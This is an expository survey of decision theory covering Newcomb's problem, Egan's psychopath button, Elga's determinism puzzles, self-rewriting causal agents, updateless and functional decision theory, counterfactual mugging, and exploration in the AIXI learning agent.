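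Lewis then concluded that one-boxers do not have to accept this moral. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave the million for people who make whichever choice EDT forbids. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The predictor therefore cannot carry out its policy. An EDT agent can never expect the choice it considers irrational to be the one that pays, so it can consistently regard two-boxers' poverty as a sign of error. Lewis called the result a standoff.

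EDT agents sometimes end up poorer too. Arntzenius describes a bettor who believes that the Yankees will win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the bettor will win. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox after either announcement, because it would rather win 2 than 1 and rather lose 1 than 2. It loses 0.7 per game on average, while a CDT agent that still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after the announcement bets on them and gains 0.7.

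The example assumes, as Arntzenius says in a footnote, that the CDT agent has no opinion about which bet it will make. An agent that was sure it would back the Yankees would take "you will lose" to mean that the Red Sox would win, and would want to change its bet. His other example, in which both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, doesn't need this assumption. EDT and CDT agents both take whatever they see. The predictor foresees this and leaves them only the small prize, while people who would leave the small prize behind find the large one.

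In some cases, other agents' success is plainly weak evidence for their way of thinking. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons well enough. The good fortune of those it spares doesn't support their way of thinking. But the demon punishes people for how they reason, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action it predicts. Any procedure that reliably ends in one-boxing earns the million, so the predictor rewards irrationality only if one already accepts the causal standard of rationality.

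Success is better evidence when the agents being compared faced the same circumstances, or when whoever is comparing them can still affect those circumstances. Before the prediction is made, a designer or a CDT agent that can rewrite itself should therefore go by the averages in the table, as the designer did at the lever machine. An agent already standing before the boxes still faces the original dispute over whether to go by the averages or the rows.

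### Egan's button

A CDT agent doesn't regret taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is still the better choice by its own standard after it has decided. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which the agent does regret its choice. In the best known, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. It wants a world without psychopaths, but not at the cost of its own life. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if it is, and not pressing is worth 0.

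The agent thinks it has a 0.05 chance of being a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so a CDT agent seems bound to press. But hardly anyone except a psychopath would press such a button. Following Arntzenius's version, suppose the probability that the agent is a psychopath is 0.9 given that it presses and 0 given that it does not. As the agent becomes more inclined to press, it becomes more confident that it is a psychopath, so pressing looks worse.

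| Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | Expected utility of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −35 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −80 |

Whether the agent decides to press the button or leave it alone, it then wishes it had chosen the other option. Neither act is ratifiable, meaning that neither still has the highest expected utility once the agent has decided on it. An EDT agent avoids this problem because it values pressing at −80 from the start and therefore leaves the button alone.

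Egan concluded that CDT gives the wrong answer and must change. Many philosophers share his intuition, but not all accept his conclusion. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem does. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* objects that Egan derives the theory's advice from one description of the situation and judges it by another that is inconsistent with the first. The paper agrees, however, that recommending unratifiable acts is a problem.

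### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that CDT ever recommended pressing based on the initial probabilities. He compares the agent to a blackjack player who has seen one of her two cards, a seven, but not the other. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that her cards total at least 17, which is a reason to ask for a third card. But she can look at her unseen card for free, so it would be foolish to act on that estimate before looking. Joyce generalises this in his principle of Full Information, which says that an agent should act on its expected utilities only when they reflect all the free evidence about what its acts are likely to cause.

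In the button case, the free evidence comes from the agent's own calculation. If the agent finds that pressing is worth 5 and considers itself free to do what it thinks best, it should become more confident that it will press. That makes it more confident that it is a psychopath, so it has to calculate again. Joyce takes his model of this process from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In one version, the agent sets the utility of the worst outcome to zero, then multiplies the probability of each act by that act's expected utility divided by the average for all its acts.

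In the first round, the probability of pressing rises from 0.056 to 0.058. The probability of being a psychopath rises to 0.053, and the value of pressing falls to 4.7. Later rounds go the same way until the probability of pressing reaches 1/9 and the probability of being a psychopath reaches 0.1. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth 0, and further calculation changes nothing. (Joyce's own example is another of Egan's, about an assassin who may have a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but spoils the aim.)

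Joyce holds that the agent may now press, refrain, or toss a coin with any bias. It will regret pressing or refraining as soon as it has decided, but he does not think this makes either act irrational. Regret over pressing is warranted only if the agent is a psychopath, which has probability 0.1 and would mean a loss of 90, and regret over refraining only if it is not, which has probability 0.9 and would mean missing a gain of 10. The expected loss is 9 in each case. Foreseen regret can still be a reason not to act when it gives the agent new information. If an expert tells someone that they will regret eating a pepper because it is insanely hot, the warning lowers the expected utility of eating it now. The agent deciding whether to press the button has already taken all such information into account.

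This is hard to accept for anyone moved by the success argument. If the agent's probabilities match the frequencies in a population, people who press get −80 on average, and people who refrain get 0. Joyce keeps his view even when the correlation is stronger and nearly everyone who takes the risk suffers for it. He argues that those who refrain almost always miss an excellent opportunity, which exactly balances the risk. He also distrusts the intuition against acting, because people tend to favour the status quo and overrate risks. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon likewise suggests that risk aversion may explain some of the discomfort with the button.

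Arntzenius arrives at the same probabilities by a different route. He dismisses the "why ain'cha rich?" argument but thinks Egan's case exposes a real defect in CDT, because a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decision. He therefore also requires an agent's probabilities for its own acts to be in equilibrium when it finishes deliberating. An equilibrium provably exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent's rule for revising its probabilities is continuous. On his view, deliberation results in these probabilities, and decision theory judges whether they are rational, not whether the act that follows is. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least".

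In the button case, Arntzenius's theory requires the agent to end deliberation with a probability of 1/9 for pressing, but doesn't determine whether it should press. Joyce treats the same 1/9 as a belief on which to base a choice, and permits either choice. Arntzenius can avoid foreseeable regret only because he no longer treats the act as what the agent decides. An agent with a real button still has to press it or not, and by the causal standard it will then wish it had done the other.

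### Whether Joyce changes only the inputs

Joyce presents his answer as ordinary CDT with better beliefs. He keeps the formula for expected utility and the instruction to maximise it. But a program that applies the formula once to the agent's initial beliefs returns "press", while a program that follows Joyce revises those beliefs first and returns a tie. Since the same initial beliefs lead to different outputs, these are two decision procedures. Both press when the agent's choice carries no information about whether it is a psychopath, and both take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing has the higher expected utility whatever probability the agent gives to each prediction. Joyce concedes that causal theorists have often written as if only the initial probabilities mattered, which he blames on their preoccupation with Newcomb's problem.

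A procedure that finds two acts equally good must still pick one, but the agent's beliefs and preferences give no reason to pick either. Joyce mentions tossing a coin. Schwarz, a philosopher who also thinks that a CDT agent should become undecided at the button, raises a similar question about the beliefs themselves. He asks whether, when deliberation could settle on any of several sets of beliefs, all of them are acceptable, and he prefers to allow only the best.

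The change in beliefs is also unusual, because the agent conditions on the result of its own arithmetic rather than on a fact about the world. A perfect reasoner would have known that result all along. Joyce accepts that such an agent could never have held the initial probabilities if it thought itself free, so in its case his answer amounts to rejecting them.

In every version, the agent's beliefs come to depend on the prizes. If pressing gained a non-psychopath 40 instead of 10, deliberation would settle at a probability of 0.31 that the agent is a psychopath. Hanany and Klibanoff's agents also changed their beliefs with the payoffs, but those payoffs were not evidence about the urn. Joyce's agent has an evidential reason to change its beliefs, because the prize for pressing affects how likely it is to press, and that likelihood is evidence about whether it is a psychopath.

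### When the past and the laws fix the choice

All these causal theorists assume that an agent can hold fixed whatever it cannot influence while it considers each act. *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this may be impossible. An agent cannot influence the past or the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what the agent does, so it cannot hold both fixed and suppose that it does something else.

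Arif Ahmed used this difficulty to argue against CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, he describes a case in which CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that it is certain to win. Let P be the proposition that the past has determined that the agent will choose the safe bet. The safe bet pays 1 if P is true and costs 10 if P is false. The bold bet pays 10 if P is true and costs 1 if P is false. The agent cannot change the past, and the bold bet is better by 9 either way, so a CDT agent chooses it. But choosing the bold bet shows that P is false, so the agent loses 1, whereas anyone who chooses the safe bet wins 1.

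Schwarz rejects Ahmed's verdict on this case, partly because it is unclear whether such a proposition lies outside the agent's control. But he shares Ahmed's intuition about a related case, in which the agent bets on the laws themselves. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) combines the two kinds of bet. Elga imagines an agent that thinks a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false, and must either raise its hand or keep it down.

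- **Betting on the laws.** The agent gets 1 if it raises its hand and D is true, or if it keeps its hand down and D is false. Otherwise it gets 0. Surely it should raise its hand.
- **Newcomb on the past.** Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets a large sum M if H is true, and a small sum T for keeping its hand down. It cannot affect H, so the reasoning that favours two boxes favours keeping its hand down.

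Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the main versions of CDT all value acts this way, but CDT handles the supposition differently from EDT. Let P₁ be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand, and P₂ its probabilities on the supposition that it keeps its hand down.

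If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so P₁(D) is at most P₁(H). Keeping its hand down in Newcomb on the past must be the better choice however small T is compared with M, which requires P₁(H) to be at most P₂(H). And if the agent keeps its hand down, H and D cannot both be true, so P₂(H) is at most P₂(not D). Therefore

P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not D).

The first quantity is the value of betting on D, and the last is the value of betting against it. Betting on D is never better, however confident the agent is that D is true.

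A causal theorist therefore has to give up one of the two answers or this whole way of valuing acts. Elga thinks there are workable ways to do each, and declines to choose. For instance, one could say that the agent's choice does influence the laws, or that supposing a different choice means supposing a different past. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a new theory meant to fit both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes a more conservative repair.

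Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep all the claims that Elga argues are inconsistent. The agent starts with the same prior in both of Elga's problems, but because the prizes differ, its beliefs about its own act move in different directions as it deliberates. By the time it acts, its probabilities differ between the two problems, whereas Elga's proof compares acts under a single set of probabilities.

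She illustrates the idea with an agent that lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected it to go. If the agent starts out 75% confident that it will stay and that the predictor expected this, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. Deliberation on Skyrms's model then makes the agent surer that it will stay. In a separate problem, a second predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected it to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is better by $5 at any probability, so the same agent becomes surer that it will go. If the agent faces both predictors at once, the prizes are added together, and neither choice is better in every state of this third problem.

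The New Jersey example shows that one prior can lead to two different final beliefs, but it had no conflict to remove, because the initial 75% already supports staying in the first problem and going in the second. Elga's inequalities, in contrast, hold for every set of probabilities, including the one that Fusco's agent reaches when it bets on the laws. Fusco also holds that keeping the hand down is better in Newcomb on the past whatever the agent believes about its own act. If that is right, keeping the hand down is better there at those final probabilities too, and by Elga's proof raising the hand cannot then be the better bet on the laws.

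To get both answers, the agent would have to suppose its acts differently in the two problems. It could hold the laws fixed when it bets on the laws, and the past fixed when its prize depends on the past. Elga lists this among the possible solutions. This approach would revise the agent's counterfactuals but not its prior. However, nobody has yet said in general which facts the agent should hold fixed, and the question is hardest when a single choice has some prizes that depend on the laws and others that depend on the past.

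## Self-rewriting causal agents and updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2020

A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week and can edit its own program today can settle in advance whether it will take one box or both. Whether it turns itself into a one-boxer depends on when the predictor examines it, as in the lever machine case, where the builder reads the agent's program.

### What a causal agent turns itself into

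Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

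Any change the agent makes to its program at time 1 will also be in the copy. If it makes no change, both will defect and it will get 1. If it turns itself into a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so a CDT agent rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, it leaves its program alone at time 3. Its preferences haven't changed, but it can no longer influence the copy, which cooperates with some probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1.

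Soares and Fallenstein generalise this. At time t, a CDT agent adopts a procedure that will always choose what would have been best by the causal counterfactuals the agent constructs at t. These start from the world as it is at t and hold fixed everything the rewrite cannot affect. Later effects of the new program, including scans and copies of it, vary with what the agent writes.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday and will face Newcomb's boxes on Friday. The prizes are the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. In one case the predictor scans the agent's program at 11 a.m. on Monday, and in the other at 1 p.m. Let q be the probability the agent assigns at noon to the 11 a.m. scan leading to a full box.

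| Time of the scan | Value at noon of becoming a one-boxer | Value at noon of remaining a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| 1 p.m. | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The successor therefore takes both boxes if the scan came before the rewrite, and one box if it came after. This holds even if the predictor doesn't fill the box until Thursday, because by noon the agent can no longer affect a prediction based on the 11 a.m. scan. If the predictor will use the later scan with probability r and the earlier one otherwise, becoming a one-boxer gains 980,000r and costs 1,000, so it is worth doing if r is above roughly 1 in 1,000.

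The successor's date also never changes, so the successor would still take both boxes if a predictor turned up ten years later with the 11 a.m. scan.

Anyone with an old copy of the program can exploit this. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, a researcher has a wealthy agent's original program and can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. If the original program would do this, the researcher can predict it and won't release the virus.

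A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself so that it cannot pay, because the researcher's forecast comes from the original program, which the agent can no longer affect. If the forecast is "will refuse", there will be no blackmail and the rewrite achieves nothing. If it is "will pay", the researcher will release the virus, and an agent that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being blackmailed would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

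### Whether the rewrite counts against CDT

A theory is self-recommending if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it when free to adopt any other. Soares and Fallenstein take the term from Skyrms (1982) and Meacham (2010), and other writers call such a theory reflectively consistent. CDT is not self-recommending, because the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma abandons it at time 1.

One defence is that the agent gets into trouble because it cannot bind itself to a plan. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described cases in which such agents follow standard decision theory through a sequence of choices that ends in disaster. They argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests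 rejecting it.

The defence of CDT would work for the ordinary Newcomb problem, because a CDT agent that can bind itself before the scan collects the million. It is harder to apply to retro blackmail, where the agent has a chance to bind itself but declines.

Defenders of CDT can also deny that a beneficial rewrite shows anything about rationality, since with the right incentives it can be rational to turn oneself into anything. If an eccentric paid a million to everyone who believed that 7 is even, that false belief might be worth acquiring. The usual answer is to count only rewrites that benefit the agent because of what it will do, which excludes both the eccentric's offer and the case of a demon that tortures good reasoners. A two-boxer can still call leaving the second box in Newcomb's problem an irrational act that happens to earn a reward.

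Another worry is that the argument relies on CDT to select its own replacement. If CDT is a poor guide to choosing between boxes, it may be a poor guide to choosing between programs. The argument still works as an objection to CDT, since nobody has to trust the theory to notice that its followers would abandon it, but it fails as a method of finding a better theory because the successor still treats everything that happened before the rewrite as CDT would. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave the choice of decision procedure to the agent and expect it to correct its own flaws.

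### Dai's proposal

In August 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai posted a proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were already debating Newcomb's problem. Dai (2009) argues from the position of a program that knows its own source code.

1. The program S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.
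2. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X receives Y. So does every program that runs something logically equivalent to S, such as a perfect predictor's model of it.
3. The physical world can be treated as a program with S running somewhere inside it, so preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs.
4. The agent does not know which program the world is. It starts with a list of candidates, a probability for each, and a utility for each way they might run. (Dai also allows preferences that do not split neatly into probabilities and utilities.)
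5. For each possible Y, S estimates how all the candidates would run if it returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility over the whole list.

Dai leaves two parts unfinished: a "mathematical intuition" that estimates the logical consequences of an output, and a way of translating human preferences into preferences about programs.

S never conditions on X. It doesn't have to rule out the candidates in which it would have received a different input, because if its output on X doesn't affect them, they add the same amount to the value of every Y. Dai shows that S can still learn, using an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and S predicts the colour of each, earning a score based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. Its output on the input "the first ball was red" matters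 only in the runs that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those runs, so S gets the best average score by giving red a probability of 4/9. An agent that conditioned on the first ball would give the same answer.

The 2009 version chooses an output for each input separately, so the agent can fail to coordinate its choices across inputs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks it to choose $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent believes that, whatever it says now, it would have said "20" with probability c had the coin landed the other way. Then "20" has an expected value of $20c and "10" has an expected value of $10(1 − c), so the agent asks for $10 if c is below ⅓.

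Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy before it looks at its input. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value, then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). With the coin, the policy "always 20" is worth 20 and the policy "always 10" is worth 10, so the agent asks for 20. This is the version of UDT that most later writers mean.

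UDT differs from CDT in that the agent chooses policies instead of actions and treats its choice as determining what its algorithm outputs wherever that algorithm runs, including in a model built from an old scan. An agent could adopt one of these changes without the other. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that adopted only the first would refuse an ordinary blackmailer who studied its present program, but would still pay the retro blackmailer. To refuse both, it must also adopt the second. Because a UDT agent has adopted the second change, it takes one box whether the predictor scanned it at 11 a.m. or at 1 p.m.

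### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted five months before Dai's proposal, shows what an agent can lose by not conditioning on its observations. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. It will never meet the predictor again, and it will gain nothing by paying.

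Before the toss, the policies have these values:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- refuse if asked: 0

After tails, paying costs 100 and refusing costs nothing. An agent that conditions on tails gives "heads" a probability of 0 and refuses. A UDT agent also knows that the coin landed tails, but it pays because it follows the policy that had an expected value of 4,950 before the flip.

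The argument that the best plan remains best after conditioning assumes that what the agent does after learning E matters only if E occurs. It does not apply to the mugging, because the predictor's payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

A causal or evidential agent may still commit to paying if someone asks it early enough. A discussion on LessWrong explains how the agent's answer depends on when it is asked, treating the prediction as a simulation built from a scan of the agent.

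| Procedure | Asked before the scan | Asked after the scan, before it learns the toss | Asked after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | pay | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | pay | pay | refuse |
| UDT | pay | pay | pay |

The CDT agent gives up once its choice can no longer affect the simulation. The EDT agent holds out longer because it still regards its choice as evidence of what the simulation will do, and it gives up only when it learns that the coin has landed tails. (The table assumes that the agent gives no probability to being the simulation itself. A CDT agent that thought it might be the simulation could have a causal reason to pay.)

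The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the problem. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to end up with $9,900. A CDT agent refuses after either result, because handing over the money causes nothing good, and is certain to end up with $0. Paying is better than refusing in every state, as in Wald's definition of dominance, so the odds of the coin do not matter. They do matter in Nesov's version, because an agent that pays after tails is worse off than one that refuses.

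### Evidential agents over time

The EDT row of the table raises the question of whether an evidential agent with several choices to make should condition on only its next action or on its whole plan for the remaining actions. The two versions agree when there is only one choice.

In one decision problem, a predictor scans an agent on Sunday. On Monday the agent may pay $100,000 to enter a game. If it enters, it opens a box on Monday night and keeps the contents. On Tuesday it may take another $1,000 or leave it. The predictor is right 99% of the time. She has put $1,000,000 in the box if she expected the agent to enter and leave the $1,000.

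An agent that conditions on its next action knows it will take the $1,000 on Tuesday, when the box will already be open. It therefore puts the chance of the million at 0.01 and values entering at 10,000 + 1,000 − 100,000 = −89,000, so it stays out. An agent that conditions on its whole plan values "enter, then leave the $1,000" at 990,000 − 100,000 = 890,000, so it enters. On Tuesday it knows what was in the box, conditions on that, and takes the $1,000. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the box empty, in which case the agent loses $99,000. Unless the agent can bind itself on Monday, considering the whole plan only makes it overrate a plan it will not carry out.

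A UDT agent also enters, but it leaves the $1,000 because it judges Tuesday's action by the value that the whole policy had before the scan. Conditioning on a plan from now on therefore differs from choosing a policy by its value under the prior.

Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem shows the same difference with a single choice. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether there is a scandal sends the investor a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. Once the message arrives, paying proves there is no scandal, so both kinds of EDT agent pay, preferring to lose $100 million rather than $150 million.

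Before any message, the policies compare quite differently:

- pay if asked: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million lost on average
- refuse if asked: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million lost on average

Paying never prevents a scandal, and agents that pay receive the message far more often. UDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay.

### Functional decision theory and guaranteed payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output that would have the best expected results if its algorithm produced it. An FDT agent considers a correlation between its action and something it can't cause only if the correlation arises through that algorithm. For instance, if a lesion causes both smoking and a fatal illness, an FDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke because its algorithm has no influence on the lesion. A CDT agent will also smoke.

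MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anyone can say which correlations these are. A predictor might do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She would not be running the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, although the problem looks much like Newcomb's. MacAskill also imagines two calculators that differ only in that one shows a minus sign whenever the other does not. He thinks that whether they run the same algorithm depends only on what the minus sign means to their users.

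Supporters of these theories have met the same difficulty in trying to formalise them. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm when someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. Even reliably finding exact copies would not be enough if an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

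MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, both boxes would be empty. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

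FDT recommends the left box. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of each action's payoff should choose the action with the highest payoff. A UDT agent that pays the counterfactual mugger also violates it.

Demski argues in the comments that the description of Bomb leaves out how agents come to face the problem. The predictor's error rate supplies the missing probabilities. If the predictor's simulation shows the agent the same scene, an agent whose policy is to take the left box dies once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent whose policy is to take the right box almost always pays $100. Judged in advance, the left-box policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski proposes that every decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that one should judge a policy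 by how well agents do under that specification.

This makes UDT's claim to success precise, since "best" now means best by the agent's own prior, but it does little to persuade someone who is looking at the bomb. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He considers it rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more.

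MacAskill prefers to evaluate actions and agents separately, each by its causal consequences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right action even when it is best to be an agent who cooperates. Everyone could agree about which program to write, but an agent running the best program would sometimes deliberately act wrongly. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to make such behaviour less strange by describing it as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory.

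### The weight on the prior

Commenting on a draft of MacAskill's critique, Demski wrote that FDT is supposed to do well in expected utility according to the prior. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who initially believes they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to their prior, but MacAskill argued that they should obviously eat the hummus.

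Demski replies, using UDT as the more concrete theory, that this compares the wrong things. UDT ranks policies, and a policy can depend on the tasting. Suppose the prior gives avocado a 0.7 chance of being the favourite, the favourite is worth 1, and the other sandwich is worth 0. "Always avocado" is worth 0.7, "always hummus" is worth 0.3, and "whichever tasted better" is worth 1. A UDT agent adopts the last policy and eats the hummus.

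The reply works against MacAskill's original example. But the objection returns if we add a predictor who gives a bonus b to people who turn out to prefer avocado, provided that they would have eaten avocado even if they had preferred hummus. "Always avocado" is then worth 0.7(1 + b), which is more than 1 if b is greater than about 0.43. With a bonus that large, a UDT agent that has discovered it prefers hummus eats avocado anyway, even though it knows it will not get the bonus. It does this because it still evaluates policies using the 0.7 probability of preferring avocado that it had before tasting.

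The prior also determines what a UDT agent does in Nesov's problem. If the probability of heads is h, the policy of paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is greater than 1/101. Two UDT agents with priors on opposite sides of 1/101 will act differently after tails, even though they agree about everything that has happened. An agent that conditions on the result has no reason to pay after tails, whatever the value of h. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) is therefore about where the two probabilities of one half in the 4,950 calculation come from.

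A UDT agent's choice of policy also depends on possibilities it never encounters. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent meets No-mega with probability z and Nesov's predictor otherwise, refusing is worth 10,000z and paying is worth 4,950(1 − z), so refusing is the better policy if z is above 0.33. A UDT agent still judges its policy by the original z even after it meets Nesov's predictor. Another commenter thought it obviously wrong to use the old probability once the agent knows whom it has met. Defenders answered that an agent has no reason to start with a z anywhere near as high as 0.33.

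It is also unclear which prior an agent should use. Nesov's agent learns about the arrangement and the toss together, so it was never in a position to know the terms without knowing the result. If it goes back to what it believed that morning, it may have given the whole arrangement almost no probability. If it keeps its knowledge of the terms and sets aside only the toss, it needs a reason for setting aside that fact and no other. (Since 2023, writers on UDT have also disputed whether an updateless agent may ever replace its prior.)

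The problem is harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) imagines a predictor that could offer an agent called Sandy favourable bets on distant digits of pi. The predictor cannot force Sandy to pay, and it will bet only if it expects her to pay when she loses. Sandy chooses by policy, but lets each new proof change how she evaluates policies. When she loses, she can prove that the digit could not have been anything else, so she stops counting the case in which she would have won and refuses to pay. The predictor foresees this and never offers her a bet.

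Demski argues that an agent in Sandy's position would rewrite itself to treat the result of a computation like any other observation. Its policy could depend on the result, but it would keep judging policies by probabilities it fixed before doing the computation. Those probabilities have to cover mathematical impossibilities, including worlds where pi has different digits. Demski suggests one model in which any set of mathematical statements starts with a 50% chance of turning out inconsistent. Demski expects any such model to be very rough, yet the agent would use it to judge all its later policies.

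## A bad prior or too little exploration in universal learning agents, 2011 to 2026

A UDT agent keeps judging policies by its original prior, however rough. An agent that instead conditions on everything it observes might overcome a bad prior if it sees enough evidence. Researchers have examined this possibility using AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, so if it keeps missing a better action in one of them, the cause cannot be that its prior excluded that environment.

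### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. After a history h of actions, observations and rewards, it gives a policy π the value

V(π, h) = Σ w(ν | h) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / Γₜ.

- Σ adds up the terms for every computable environment ν. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.
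- E[…] is the expected total if ν is the true environment and the agent follows π from now on.
- rₜ is the reward at the next step, t, and γₜ is the weight the agent puts on it. The weights usually shrink over time, so distant rewards count for less.
- Γₜ is the sum of all the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1.
- w(ν | h) is the probability of ν after conditioning on the history. It equals w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h), where ν(h) is the probability ν gave to the observations and rewards so far, and ξ(h) is the average of that probability over all environments, weighted by the prior. The average ξ is called the universal mixture.
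- w(ν) is the prior, 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less probable.

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. A policy can involve trying an unfamiliar action now and using the result later, so its value already includes the benefit of learning. No computer can calculate this value exactly.

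The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice turned out to matter far more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts, where it changes the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had called the agent's planning horizon the model's only significant arbitrary choice.

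### An action the agent never tries

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 every round, forever. The agent has never tried the second. It believes the second has a 0.4 probability of giving a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and a 0.6 probability of doing permanent damage, so that every later round gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does.

The safe action is worth 0.5 and the untried one 0.4, so the agent takes the safe action and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted that reward with certainty, so conditioning leaves the probability at 0.4, and the agent faces the same choice in the next round. If the untried action would have given a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.5 every round forever and never sees an unexpected reward.

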